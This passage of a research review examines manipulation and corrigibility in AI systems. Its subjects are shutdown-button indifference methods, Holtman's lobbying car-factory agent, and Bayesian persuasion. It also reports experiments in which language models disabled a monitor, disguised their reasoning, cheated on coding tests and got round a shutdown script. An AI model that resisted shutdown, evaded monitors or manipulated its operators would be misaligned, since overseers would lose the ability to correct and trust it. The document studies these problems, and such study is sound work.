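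More data barely helps, because it affects the bound only as simple events gradually stop being unprecedented. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

They also tested part of the argument on a real model, Mixtral. One copy played a student, and they trained another to earn reward as its teacher. The teacher earned more when the student's replies sounded positive, and its KL divergence from the original model was limited to either 10 or 20 nats over a whole conversation. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and an empty reply counted as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Nearly all the divergence came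 at the start, because once both sides were silent, the original model also predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the teacher managed this only some of the time. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the original model's conversations to those of the 10-nat teacher in 85% of comparisons, and to those of the 20-nat teacher in 89%.

A budget of 10 nats allows behaviour that the base model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers ignore their students even that often, so the trained policy was probably further from real people than from the model of them. The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory, because silence is simple for reasons other than maximising reward, and the result was only a bad teacher. But it does show a system using a small budget to settle into behaviour that its base model rarely produces. A limit on the average number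 of nats per word would miss this, because a single switch in behaviour adds little to the average over a long conversation, even if it uses many nats.

Other measures of distance can work less well than KL divergence. Total variation distance, for example, is the largest difference between the probabilities of any set of outcomes under two policies. If the base policy never took a catastrophic action, a total variation limit of 0.05 would still let a system take it 5% of the time, while a limit on KL divergence would rule it out.

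Cohen and colleagues' own remedy is a pessimistic predictor, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis gives it. If three such hypotheses give an action probabilities of 5%, 1% and zero, the predictor uses zero. The probabilities may then add up to less than 1, and the system asks a person for help with probability equal to the shortfall. With high probability, a KL limit based on this predictor is at least as strict as one based on the trusted people themselves. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, and it might often have to ask for help. It could also keep a system from finding good solutions that no human would have tried.

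Even this remedy rules out only what the trusted people never do, and people do flatter their managers. If they do so in one report out of a hundred, then even with a perfect model of them, the assistant could flatter its manager four weeks in a row within a budget of 20 nats.

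## Theory: changing the objective instead of the actions

Banning flattery, or making it harder, leaves the assistant with an objective that rewards flattery. The main alternative is to leave every manipulative action available and change the objective so that manipulation does not help the system achieve it.

### Corrigibility

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls a system corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction. At the least, the system must let its programmers alter it or turn it off, and must not try to manipulate or deceive them. It should also repair or report broken safety measures. Even when it builds new subsystems, it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it.

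Most objectives conflict with these requirements. A system usually achieves less of its current goal once its programmers replace that goal, so it has an incentive to convince them that nothing needs fixing. Adding a penalty for manipulation to the objective would run into the nearest-unblocked-strategy problem. Soares and colleagues also think it is a mistake to build a system that searches for ways around such a penalty, even if its designers expect the search to fail. They object to blocking particular channels for the same reason, and compare it to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

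They study a small version of the problem, in which the only correction is a shutdown button. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a system expects a score of 10 if it keeps running and $c$ if it shuts down on request, and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the button. Persuading them not to press it would lower that chance to 10%, but would also lower the score for running to 9. The system's expected score is $5 + 0.5c$ if it leaves the programmers alone and $0.9 \times 9 + 0.1c = 8.1 + 0.1c$ if it persuades them. Persuasion therefore gives the higher expected score whenever $c$ is below 7.75.

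Too large a reward for shutting down causes the opposite problem. Suppose the system can give up 1 point to alarm the programmers so that they press the button 90% of the time. It gains by doing this whenever $c$ is above 10.25. Between 7.75 and 10.25, it scores highest by leaving them alone. The fewer points manipulation takes, the narrower this range becomes, until only $c = 10$ is safe.

### Compensating the system for being corrected

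An indifference method sets this reward automatically, so that the system expects the same score whatever the operator decides. Soares and colleagues analyse a version that Stuart Armstrong, one of the four, had devised. Let $U_N$ be the normal objective and $U_S$ an objective that rewards shutting down. After its first action $a$, the system gets $U_N$ if nobody presses the button and $U_S + f(a)$ if somebody does, where

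$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}; a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{pressed}; a].$$

The first part of $f$ gives the system all the utility it would have gotten by continuing to run, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. Such a system provably won't give up any $U_N$ just to change the chance that somebody presses the button.

This still leaves a strange incentive to manipulate. Before the button is pressed, the system acts as if it were certain that nobody will press it. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Watching the coin is worth 5. But the system could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so under the formula, building the arm is worth 10.

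If programmers replace the arm, the system gains by getting them to shut it down whenever its luck is bad. If they tend to shut it down after something that counts as very good news under its objective, it has an incentive to change that tendency. It also has no reason to make its subsystems obey the button. If it were writing software for heavy machinery, it wouldn't accept even a slight inconvenience to make the machines stop on command.

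### The car factory

Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, extends indifference from a shutdown button to any change of goals. People use an input terminal to upload a reward function, which they can replace at any time. A fixed outer function pays the system whatever the current reward function pays, and adds a balancing term when the people replace it:

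$$R = i(x, x') + V_p - V_i.$$

Here $i$ is the new reward function and $p$ the old one, and $x$ and $x'$ are the states of the world before and after the step. $V_p$ is the most reward the system could expect from now on under the old function if nobody ever changed it, and $V_i$ is the same for the new function. When the reward function doesn't change, $p$ equals $i$ and the term is zero.

The balancing term depends on the actual state of the world at the time of the update. This prevents the coin trick, because after tails the old goal is worth 0, so the compensation for losing it is also 0.

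Holtman tests the layer in a simulated car factory that runs for 25 steps. At each step, the agent can build ten petrol cars, build ten electric cars, or build nine petrol cars and use the remaining resources to lobby the public. At first, a petrol car is worth 2 points and an electric car 1. After the sixth step, the people update the reward function so that each petrol car is worth −2 points. Each round of lobbying delays this update by $L$ steps, where $L$ is the agent's lobbying power.

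Without the balancing term, the agent earns 20 points a step before the update and 10 points a step after it. It gives up one petrol car, or 2 points, for each round of lobbying, but gains 10 points for each step of delay. With the balancing term, it gains nothing from delay. If 19 steps remain, the agent would have earned $19 \times 20 = 380$ points under the old goal and will earn 190 under the new one (ignoring the discount on later rewards), so it receives the missing 190 as compensation.

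The last column of the table shows a second world, in which the people can also take direct action against the factory.

| Lobbying power $L$ | No balancing term, first world | Balancing term, first world | Balancing term, second world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | no lobbying | no lobbying | no lobbying |
| 0.2 | lobbies | no lobbying | no lobbying |
| 0.4 | lobbies | no lobbying | lobbies |
| 0.8 | lobbies | no lobbying | lobbies |
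| 1.0 | lobbies | no lobbying | no lobbying |
| 5.0 | lobbies, and the update never comes | no lobbying | no lobbying |

In the second world, if the factory keeps building petrol cars after the update, the people conclude that something has broken. Three steps later, they attack the factory and disable the machines that make petrol cars. The agent can also delay this attack by lobbying.

The attack never happens, because an agent with the balancing term switches to electric cars as soon as the update arrives. But the term contains $V_p$, the value of an imaginary future in which the agent keeps pursuing the old goal. Holtman proves that until an update, the agent acts exactly as if its reward function would never change. In the second world, an agent whose reward function never changed would build petrol cars after the update and provoke the attack, so it would delay the update to delay the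 attack. The agent with the balancing term therefore delays the update too.

This matters only for middling values of $L$. At $L = 0.8$, an agent that ignored the update and lobbied at every step afterwards could stretch the three steps before the attack to 15, because $3 + 0.8 \times 15 = 15$. That would last until the factory's final step if the update came after step 10 instead of step 6, and the agent can achieve this by lobbying five times beforehand, because $6 + 0.8 \times 5 = 10$. At $L = 1$, each round of lobbying adds a whole step, so the agent could hold off the attack indefinitely once the update had come and gains nothing by starting early. When $L$ is 0.3 or less, early lobbying adds too little delay to be worthwhile.

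Holtman finds it encouraging that the layer works better as the agent becomes more powerful. I put little weight on this, since the powerful agent leaves people alone before the update only because it could manipulate them so effectively afterwards. The result might be different if the agent had to act early.

Acting as if the goal will never change has other drawbacks. In another simulation, the agent can pause production for one step to build extra machinery for petrol cars. If this option comes up at step 6, the agent takes it, even though the update arrives before it has used the machinery. Holtman calls this bureaucratic blindness, and compares it to a government agency that keeps granting subsidies under a discredited policy until the day the policy changes. But an official who plans this way also won't spend time lobbying to save the policy.

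*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) turns the blindness into a general design method. The system builds a model that differs by design from the real world, finds the best action in that model, and takes the same action in reality. One example is the counterfactual oracle, which optimises its answers for the case where nobody reads them.

These methods protect only the process of correction. If the current reward function is the manager's approval, an assistant with Holtman's layer still flatters the manager just as much as before, but it won't use flattery to stop the manager from changing its goal.

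### Delicate states

Path-specific objectives can cover flattery too, because designers can choose which part of the world the system should have no reason to influence. Farquhar and colleagues call such a part delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate deliberately, as a person's political beliefs are. Designers may be unable to say which beliefs a recommender should encourage, and it may be unethical for them to try.

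As the first section described, the method scores an action $a$ as if it had not affected the delicate state:

$$R\big(a, Z(\bar{a})\big),$$

where $Z(\bar{a})$ is that state under some default action $\bar{a}$.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point. The short route would earn 10, but a person is standing in the way, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. If the person's position is the delicate state, the agent evaluates each action as if the person were still on the path. The short route then seems worthless even after a push, so the agent takes the long one.

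If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent does take the short route. Farquhar and colleagues consider this sensible in many cases, because the agent adapts to events without engineering them. This behavior is less reassuring when the delicate state is an operator's beliefs. A system that had accidentally misled its operator could exploit the false belief, and its objective would not reward it for correcting the operator.

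The method's safety depends on whether a state is unstable or only manipulable. A state is manipulable if deliberate action can easily cause harm through it, and unstable if actions with some other purpose can easily do so. A puzzle box is manipulable but stable, because it opens under the right pressure in the right places but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet. Removing the incentive to manipulate is enough for a state like this, because the system no longer looks for the actions that would cause harm. It isn't enough for an unstable state, because actions taken for other reasons can still easily cause harm.

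Farquhar and colleagues tested this approach on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users became more interested in whatever the system showed them. Training included the same population-based outer loop as in Krueger and colleagues' tests. Farquhar and colleagues treated the users' preferences as delicate and tried three ways of estimating how those preferences would have developed by default. All three slowed the drift in preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even a recommender that chose articles at random changed users' preferences somewhat, and an accurate one changed them faster because it kept showing people the topics they already liked.

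Choosing the delicate state is also difficult. If the designers of the weekly-report assistant treat the manager's whole opinion as delicate, the assistant gains nothing from flattery or from a clear and truthful report. The designers would have to separate the manager's beliefs about the project from the manager's vanity, and estimate what each would have been after a default report. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to divide real situations this way, that beliefs are hard to observe, and that deciding what counts as delicate is a complicated ethical question.

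### Obedience, vigilance and caution

A system with no incentive to influence the operator's instructions can still ruin the operator's ability to give good ones. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) therefore defines what the system's behaviour should achieve, whatever its incentives. Let $H = 0$ mean that the human asks for shutdown, and $S = 0$ that the system and any subagents have shut down. Let $U$ be the human's utility, with 0 as a neutral level.

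- **Obedience** means that the system shuts down whenever the human asks: $P(S = 0 \mid \text{do}(H = 0)) = 1$. The "do" means that this must hold even if something outside the model makes the human ask.
- **Vigilance** means that the human asks for shutdown whenever, given what the human knows, letting the system continue has a lower expected utility than shutting it down.
- **Caution** means that shutting the system down wouldn't leave the human below the neutral level on average: $\mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}] \geq 0$.

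Caution is needed because a system could otherwise make itself so indispensable that shutdown would be a disaster, and even a vigilant human would then have no reason to request it. Carey and Everitt prove that if a system is obedient, is cautious and ensures that the human is vigilant, the human's expected utility is at least 0.

They also give an example in which indifference fails. A human operator is equally likely to want the system shut down or kept running. Left alone, the operator asks for shutdown exactly when they want it. If the system manipulates them, they may not ask even when they want it shut down.

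When nobody asks for shutdown, the system earns 1 for continuing to run, plus a bonus $\gamma$ if it has manipulated the operator. For example, a chatbot might be rewarded for the time people spend with it, and its flattery might both keep them talking and cloud their judgement. A utility-indifferent system chooses its first action as if nobody will ask for shutdown. Leaving the operator alone is then worth 1 and manipulating them is worth $1 + \gamma$, so the system manipulates them however small $\gamma$ is.

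It does this without aiming to prevent a shutdown request, and it would obey one. But the manipulation sometimes stops an operator who wants shutdown from asking for it. The operator's utility is then −4, which lowers the average over all cases to −0.25. The operator would have done at least as well with a system that always shut down. Causal indifference, an improved version that does give systems a reason to keep their subagents obedient, leads to the same choice here.

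To prove that indifference methods satisfy their criterion, Carey and Everitt have to assume, among other things, that an indifferent system will leave the human vigilant. The example shows how that assumption can fail.

Their own criterion still permits a lot of manipulation. It rules out using threats, deception or withheld information to avoid a shutdown the human ought to request. But the system may still influence the human's mood, preferences or instructions about anything else, as long as the human is better off with it running than shut down. It could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, and it might even manipulate the human into being vigilant.

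### Uncertainty about the goal

Another approach gives the system the goal of serving the human but leaves it uncertain about what the human wants. In the off-switch game, a small model by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, such a system keeps its off switch working because a request to shut down is evidence that continuing would be bad. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that this result weakens if the human is irrational or the system is overconfident. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a later result that private information can lead even well-aligned systems to resist shutdown.

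Carey and Everitt show that a system of this kind may also manipulate. Suppose a person wants one of three things, and manipulation makes them report the next one on the list. The system can manipulate them and then correct for the distortion when it reads their report. If it is right about how manipulation affects them, their expected utility can exceed 2/3. If manipulation doesn't change their report, the same correction lowers it to −2/3. Leaving the person alone and doing what they ask gives 2/3 in both cases.

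### Adding an action instead of removing one

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) starts from the problem that if a system gains by refusing correction and its designers ban refusal, it can look for a way to prevent the request. In the previous section's example, the agent scored 0.81 by disabling the stop button first, compared with an average of 0.45 by going straight to its goal and risking being stopped. Rewarding the agent for accepting shutdown doesn't help either, because it may then cause shutdown requests that nobody would otherwise have made.

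Hudson's method gives the agent a free option to refuse. With that option available, going straight to the goal and refusing to stop is worth 0.9, so the detour to the button is a waste of time. The method then sets a new reward for each action, equal to what the action would have earned if the agent had refused any correction, plus a small bonus $\delta$ for accepting it:

| Action | Value under the original goal | New reward |
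|---|---|---|
| go straight, refuse correction | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| go straight, accept correction | 0.45 | $0.9 + \delta$ |
| disable the button, refuse correction | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| disable the button, accept correction | 0.81 | $0.81 + \delta$ |

The agent now does best by going straight to the goal and stopping if asked. It must optimise only this immediate reward, because otherwise it would again gain from surviving to collect later rewards.

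Hudson proves that the method works for nearly any goal and does not reduce performance before a correction is requested, assuming that an action has the same effects whichever goal the agent holds. The method has two limits that matter for manipulation. It discourages ways of preventing correction only if they have some downside for the agent, and writing a reassuring sentence in a report may have none. It is also designed to preserve the actions that served the original goal, so an assistant that flattered its manager for approval would keep doing so.

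A test with language models shows the same pattern. Hudson gave three models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. When the prompt set passing the tests as the goal and mentioned that the models could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. When the prompt gave them the transformed goal, the figure fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. They still cheated about 92% of the time. The models received the transformed goal only as an instruction, so the test doesn't show how models trained on it would behave.

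### Ranking safety above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that no single reward can satisfy all the formal requirements for corrigibility in every environment where a system can tamper with its reward and the reward wrongly favours some catastrophes. Nayebi instead proposes five separate objectives, in order of priority: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding large or irreversible effects, and doing the task. Their weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can justify a lie.

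This rules out false flattery, but a system can still get the maximum score for truthfulness with a report that mentions only the good news, as long as every sentence is true. Nayebi also proves that the human benefits overall, assuming the human is vigilant in Carey and Everitt's sense. That assumption fails if a selection of true statements can stop people from asking for shutdown when they should.

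### Doubts about the problem and the price

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, questions whether the incentive to resist correction is as general as others in this literature suppose. Staying switched on helps a system achieve many individual goals, but a system may have several goals at once, including respect for what people want, and these can give it reasons not to resist. He treats non-manipulation as a separate requirement and focuses on shutting a system down when its continued operation would be catastrophic.

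The experiment he examines most closely is also about shutdown rather than manipulation. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. The three most capable models got round the script between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. The models were resisting a script, so the result is weak evidence of whether they would try to change a person's mind.

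Thorstad also argues that the technical solutions reduce performance too much. Holtman's agent, with its unused machinery, is a small example. Hudson's theorem is a partial answer, since it implies no loss of performance until somebody requests a correction, but it doesn't cover objectives that reward manipulation for other reasons.

### What designers must know in advance

Each approach requires different knowledge from its designers and leaves different kinds of influence in place.

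| Approach | What designers must identify | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| restricting actions | the dangerous actions, or a list of safe ones | an incentive to manipulate by any permitted means |
| indifference methods | the channel through which corrections arrive | manipulation that serves the current goal, and damage to the operator's judgement as a side effect |
| path-specific objectives | the delicate states, and how they would develop by default | accidental influence |
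| obedience, vigilance and caution | what the operator values | manipulation that comes with larger benefits |

The channel for corrections is the easiest of these to identify, because the designers build it themselves. Holtman accepts the gaps in the safety layer mainly because nobody can build a sensor that reliably detects unwanted manipulation, whereas a signal from an input terminal is easy to provide. Restricting actions can be just as easy when the list of permitted actions is short, but it becomes unworkable when the system writes free text. With path-specific objectives, designers don't have to list manipulative sentences, but they do have to predict what an operator would have believed in a situation that never occurred.

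The last approach gives the strongest guarantee but has the most demanding requirements. Vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility, and designers who could write that down could tell the system to maximise it. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this circularity and suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan, training systems to explain the consequences of their proposals, and rewarding actions with small or reversible effects. Their guarantee requires the human to be vigilant with probability 1, and they expect some existing methods to fall short of that.

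## Experiments with people: how much influence fits through a narrow channel

The guarantees in the previous section hold only if a human asks for shutdown at the right time. Designers limit what a system can say partly to protect that human, since a system that can only answer "yes" or "no" can't make a long emotional appeal. How much influence still gets through depends partly on how people respond. Psychologists and political scientists have measured this influence in experiments, and economists have a theory that predicts it for an ideally rational reader.

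### A prosecutor with two messages

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies a sender who chooses what a receiver will learn before the receiver acts. The main example is a prosecutor and a judge. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, while the prosecutor wants a conviction either way. Both initially think there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor decides which forensic tests to run and which witnesses to question, but must by law report all the findings honestly.

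Without an investigation the judge always acquits, because innocence is more likely. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30% of the time. The prosecutor's best investigation doubles that. It has two possible results, "guilty" and "innocent". Every guilty defendant gets the result "guilty", but so do three in seven innocent ones. The result "guilty" therefore comes up with probability

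$$0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times \tfrac{3}{7} = 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6.$$

Half of that 0.6 comes from guilty defendants, so after hearing "guilty" the judge puts the chance of guilt at 50%. She is then indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and by assumption she breaks ties in the prosecutor's favour. After "innocent" she is certain of innocence and acquits. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that 70% are innocent and knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

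No other investigation does better. The judge convicts only when she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely, and her beliefs after the investigation must average out to the 30% she started with. If she convicts with probability $q$, then $0.5q$ can't exceed 0.3, so $q$ is at most 0.6. For a yes-or-no decision like this one, a sender also gains nothing from having more than two messages. If two different results both led to conviction, the prosecutor could merge them into one and the judge would still convict.

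This is a problem for the low-bandwidth oracle, which in its most restricted form can say only "yes" or "no". One word may well be too little to persuade anyone to release it. But if a rational operator consults the oracle about a yes-or-no decision, one word can influence that decision as much as any longer message could.

A stricter standard of proof limits the prosecutor. If the prior probability of guilt is $p$ and the judge convicts only when their confidence in guilt is at least $T$, where $T$ is above $p$, the prosecutor can get convictions in at most $p/T$ of cases. With a prior of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.9, the maximum is 0.3/0.9, or about 33%, and only one convicted defendant in ten would be innocent.

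### What one more message is worth

Message limits matter more when the receiver has many options. Aybas and Turkel (2026), in *Persuasion with Coarse Communication*, work out how much they matter. Let $V(k)$ be the best average payoff a sender can get with $k$ messages, on a scale where the sender's worst outcome is worth zero. They prove that

$$V(k+1) - V(k) \;\leq\; \frac{2}{k-1}\,V(k).$$

A third message can add at most 200% to what two messages achieve, and a fourth at most 100% to what three achieve. For an operator with a list of 32 vetted answers, a 33rd would add at most about 6.5%.

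The bound holds because a sender who loses one message can merge two messages into one. In the best scheme with $k+1$ messages, each message contributes part of the average payoff, and the two smallest contributions make up at most $2/(k+1)$ of the total. If the sender merges those two messages, the merged message contributes at least zero and the other contributions stay the same. So $V(k)$ is at least $(k-1)/(k+1)$ times $V(k+1)$, which rearranges to the bound.

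These gains compound, so the bound allows a ratio of up to 28 between eight messages and two. Consider an invented example of a kind of decision that Aybas and Turkel solve exactly. A machine has one of eight equally likely faults. Its owner replaces a part only when at least 90% sure that part is faulty, and a repairer earns the same from any replacement.

| Messages available | Chance of a replacement | Chance that the replaced part is faulty |
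|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.9% | 90% |
| 4 | 41.7% | 90% |
| 7 | 83.3% | 90% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% |

With fewer than eight messages, one message has to leave the owner doing nothing, and each of the others can name one part. The repairer names that part whenever it is faulty, and also when another part is faulty, just often enough that the owner stays 90% sure the named part is at fault. The repairer can therefore name each of these parts with probability 0.125/0.9, or 13.9%. With eight messages, the repairer can name the faulty part every time. The narrow channel limits the repairer's influence, but it also prevents the owner from learning what is wrong with the machine. At 90%, the owner is indifferent between replacing the part and leaving it, so the messages in the first three rows are worth nothing to the owner on average.

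Dughmi, Kempe and Qiang (2018) had earlier found, in *Persuasion with Limited Communication*, that the effect of limiting messages varies widely between decisions. In some, a sender with $M$ messages gets only around $M/n$ of the unrestricted payoff, where $n$ is the number of possible states of the world. In others, very few messages are enough. For example, suppose a buyer values an item at 1, 2, 3 or 4, with probabilities 2/12, 1/12, 2/12 and 7/12. A seller who knows only these probabilities charges 4, and five buyers in twelve decline. A mediator who knows the buyer's value and can send one of two signals can get the seller to charge 1 after one signal and 3 after the other, so that every buyer accepts. An operator therefore can't tell how much influence remains just by counting the permitted messages.

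Dughmi and colleagues also prove that finding even a roughly optimal scheme under a message limit is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast method that works in every case. This difficulty arises in the hardest cases and doesn't protect the receiver in a decision like the judge's, where the best scheme can be found with a few lines of arithmetic.

### How a receiver can lose

The judge is right just as often with the prosecutor's investigation as without it. Without it, she would acquit everyone and be right 70% of the time. With it, she correctly acquits 40% of defendants and convicts the other 60%, about half of them correctly, which again comes to 70%. A rational receiver who understands how the sender chose the evidence can always ignore it, so on average it can't leave her worse off than having no evidence. But an honest investigation would have made the judge right every time, and the prosecutor's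 version harms defendants, since 30% of them are innocent people she convicts but would otherwise have acquitted.

The guarantee depends on the judge knowing what kind of investigation the prosecutor is running. If she wrongly believed that investigations always reveal the truth, the prosecutor could arrange for every one to return "guilty". She would then convict everybody and be right 30% of the time, a drop of 40 percentage points caused by her mistake about the sender, even though the channel still carries only two messages. In this model, a message can harm its receiver on average only if the receiver reasons badly or is mistaken about where the message comes from.

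The sender's side of the model is just as idealised. The prosecutor commits to an investigation in advance and can't hide or alter the result. The model also rules out bribes and threats, because the sender can't change the judge's payoffs. A trained AI system whose weights no longer change is a little like a committed sender, because an operator could ask it many questions with known answers and measure how often its "yes" is wrong. This works only if the system answers real questions the same way as test questions. Tadepalli's forum post *Bayesian persuasion*, which shares the paper's title, applies the model to persuasive AI. A commenter there expects that in most real cases nobody could list the possible states of the world, which the receiver needs to do before doing any of this arithmetic.

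### Steering people with rewards alone

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested how far a program, which they called the adversary, could steer people without using words. Participants chose 100 times between a left and a right square. After each choice they saw either a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad one. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay. Its objective was to get people to choose one square, the target, as often as possible. It couldn't just make the target pay more, because it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square.

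Because training such a program directly on people would have taken far too long, Dezfouli and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict the choices of 484 people who had done the task without an adversary. They then trained the adversary on this simulated person by reinforcement learning and tested it on 157 new participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. These participants chose the target 70% of the time on average, although both options had the same number of rewards. The simulated person had chosen it 76.4% of the time.

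The adversary gained most of this by hiding rewards. It began by rewarding the target steadily. Once a participant was choosing the target regularly, it used up the other square's rewards on turns when the participant was unlikely to choose that square. Some simulated participants tried the other square, found nothing and went straight back to the target, so the adversary learned to place a reward on the other square for that next turn. A rule against false statements would have blocked none of this, because every face that participants saw was accurate. Such a rule also wouldn't block a weekly report containing only true good news.

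A second experiment gave the adversary even less control. Participants had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one, which made up a tenth of the 350 trials. The adversary could choose the order of the symbols but not how many of each appeared. It couldn't see how anyone responded, so everybody faced the same strategy. The 139 participants made 11.7 errors on average, 23% more than the average of 9.5 when the order was random. Dezfouli and colleagues analysed only people who made fewer than 32 errors, so the result doesn't cover the least attentive participants.

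The third task was a ten-round investment game. In each round the participant received 20 units and could invest any part of them. The experimenter tripled the investment and passed it to the adversary, which returned 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of it. One adversary, trained to earn as much as possible, made generous repayments at first, cut them sharply once people were investing, and returned nothing in the last round. Against 209 participants it earned significantly more than a player that repaid at random. Another adversary, trained to equalise the two sides' earnings, left a significantly smaller gap with 155 other participants. The two adversaries had the same five repayment options and differed only in their objectives.

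The steering worked less well without a good model of the person. When Dezfouli and colleagues set the adversary trained on human data against a standard Q-learning algorithm, the target's share fell to 55.2%. When they set an adversary trained against Q-learning against the simulated human, the share was only 58.1%.

### A hand-written rule does as well

The 484 people's choices came from the same line of research as a public competition that Dan and Loewenstein announced in 2019. Researchers submitted rules for placing 25 rewards on each side, and the organisers tested the rules on 3,521 participants. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe their winning entry in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. They wrote the rule by hand, starting from a hunch that people like regularity, and did not train a model of human choice.

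Early in the session, every second choice of the target earned a reward. Later it was every third, then every fourth, then every fifth. People who kept choosing the target could discover each new pattern and see it confirmed. If they tried the other side, the pattern stopped until they had gone back to the target for a while. The rule placed the other side's rewards on turns when people were following the pattern, and put any remaining ones at the end.

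The 262 people who faced this rule chose the target 69.8% of the time, almost the same as with the trained adversary, though the two studies used different samples, so we can't tell from them which method is better. Steering people through one bit of feedback at a time therefore does not require a very capable system. It doesn't require observing their choices either, since the best entry that fixed all its rewards in advance did only about five percentage points worse. Wiping a system's memory of a person between answers would therefore remove some of this influence, but probably not most of it.

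Participants under the winning rule collected about 25 rewards, no better than choosing at random. Those who split their choices more evenly found 28. Like the judge, the average participant would have done about as well by ignoring the feedback. But the judge knew who had designed her evidence, whereas these participants didn't know that each side had 25 rewards or that a program was moving them around, so they reasonably took a long run of failures on one side to mean that it rarely gave rewards.

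Shani-Narkiss and colleagues can't say whether people liked the pattern itself, the feeling of control or the lower uncertainty. The standardised effect was very large, at 1.16. They contrast it with a meta-analysis of nudges, small changes to how people encounter a choice, which put the average effect at 0.04 after correcting for the tendency to publish successes. They also warn that results may not carry over from a controlled task to ordinary life. One reason for caution is that the choice between two squares mattered very little. Participants had no prior opinion about the squares and no other source of information, and a mistake cost them a cent.

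### When the system can talk

Open conversation gives a system far more possible moves. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Long conversations full of information were the most persuasive. The researchers cautioned that it was unclear whether people would choose to have such conversations outside a study.

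The sequel, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with skilled humans in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included world-championship debaters, professional canvassers and the winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the experts picked their own issues, did research and hours of practice beforehand, and could win £1,000 bonuses. In one test, AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

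One part of this study comes close to a direct test of channel width. The experts got a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at key moments. They still lost, but when the AI had to answer at human speed and in messages of human length, they could tie with it. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage came from delivering more information more quickly. Capping speed and length removed the AI's advantage over coached experts, but left it as persuasive as some of the best human persuaders available. Such a cap is also far looser than a vetted list, because a message of ordinary length can still make almost any argument.

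### Eight weeks of hints and one open argument

People in these studies talk about the topic because the researchers ask them to. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied a chatbot that has to wait for a chance to bring the topic up. They built their own chatbot platform and gave registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota four weeks to get used to it. Then they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks.

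One of three groups used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It could do so only when the subject fitted naturally, and at most once per session. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of these two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

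| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical number of words on the topic, per conversation | 54 | 212 |
| Rise in ratings of "trying to persuade", in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |

The 1-point figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the effect on the full three-question scale narrowly passes the test that Velez and colleagues planned.

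The covert chatbot rarely got a chance to argue. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because it comes up naturally in talk about jobs and money, and because few Americans have firm views on it. But after five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered the subject. The researchers then gave every group economics news and suggested conversation topics, which raised the figure to 60%. Basic income still came up in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations.

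But rarity explains only a small part of the difference. Being in the covert group raised a person's chance of hearing the assigned argument by 51 percentage points, so the estimated effect on those it reached is 0.034/0.51, or roughly 0.07 standard deviations. The open conversation still had about five times that effect. People whose earlier chats suggested plenty of openings were also no more persuaded than those with the fewest, even though they encountered an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78.

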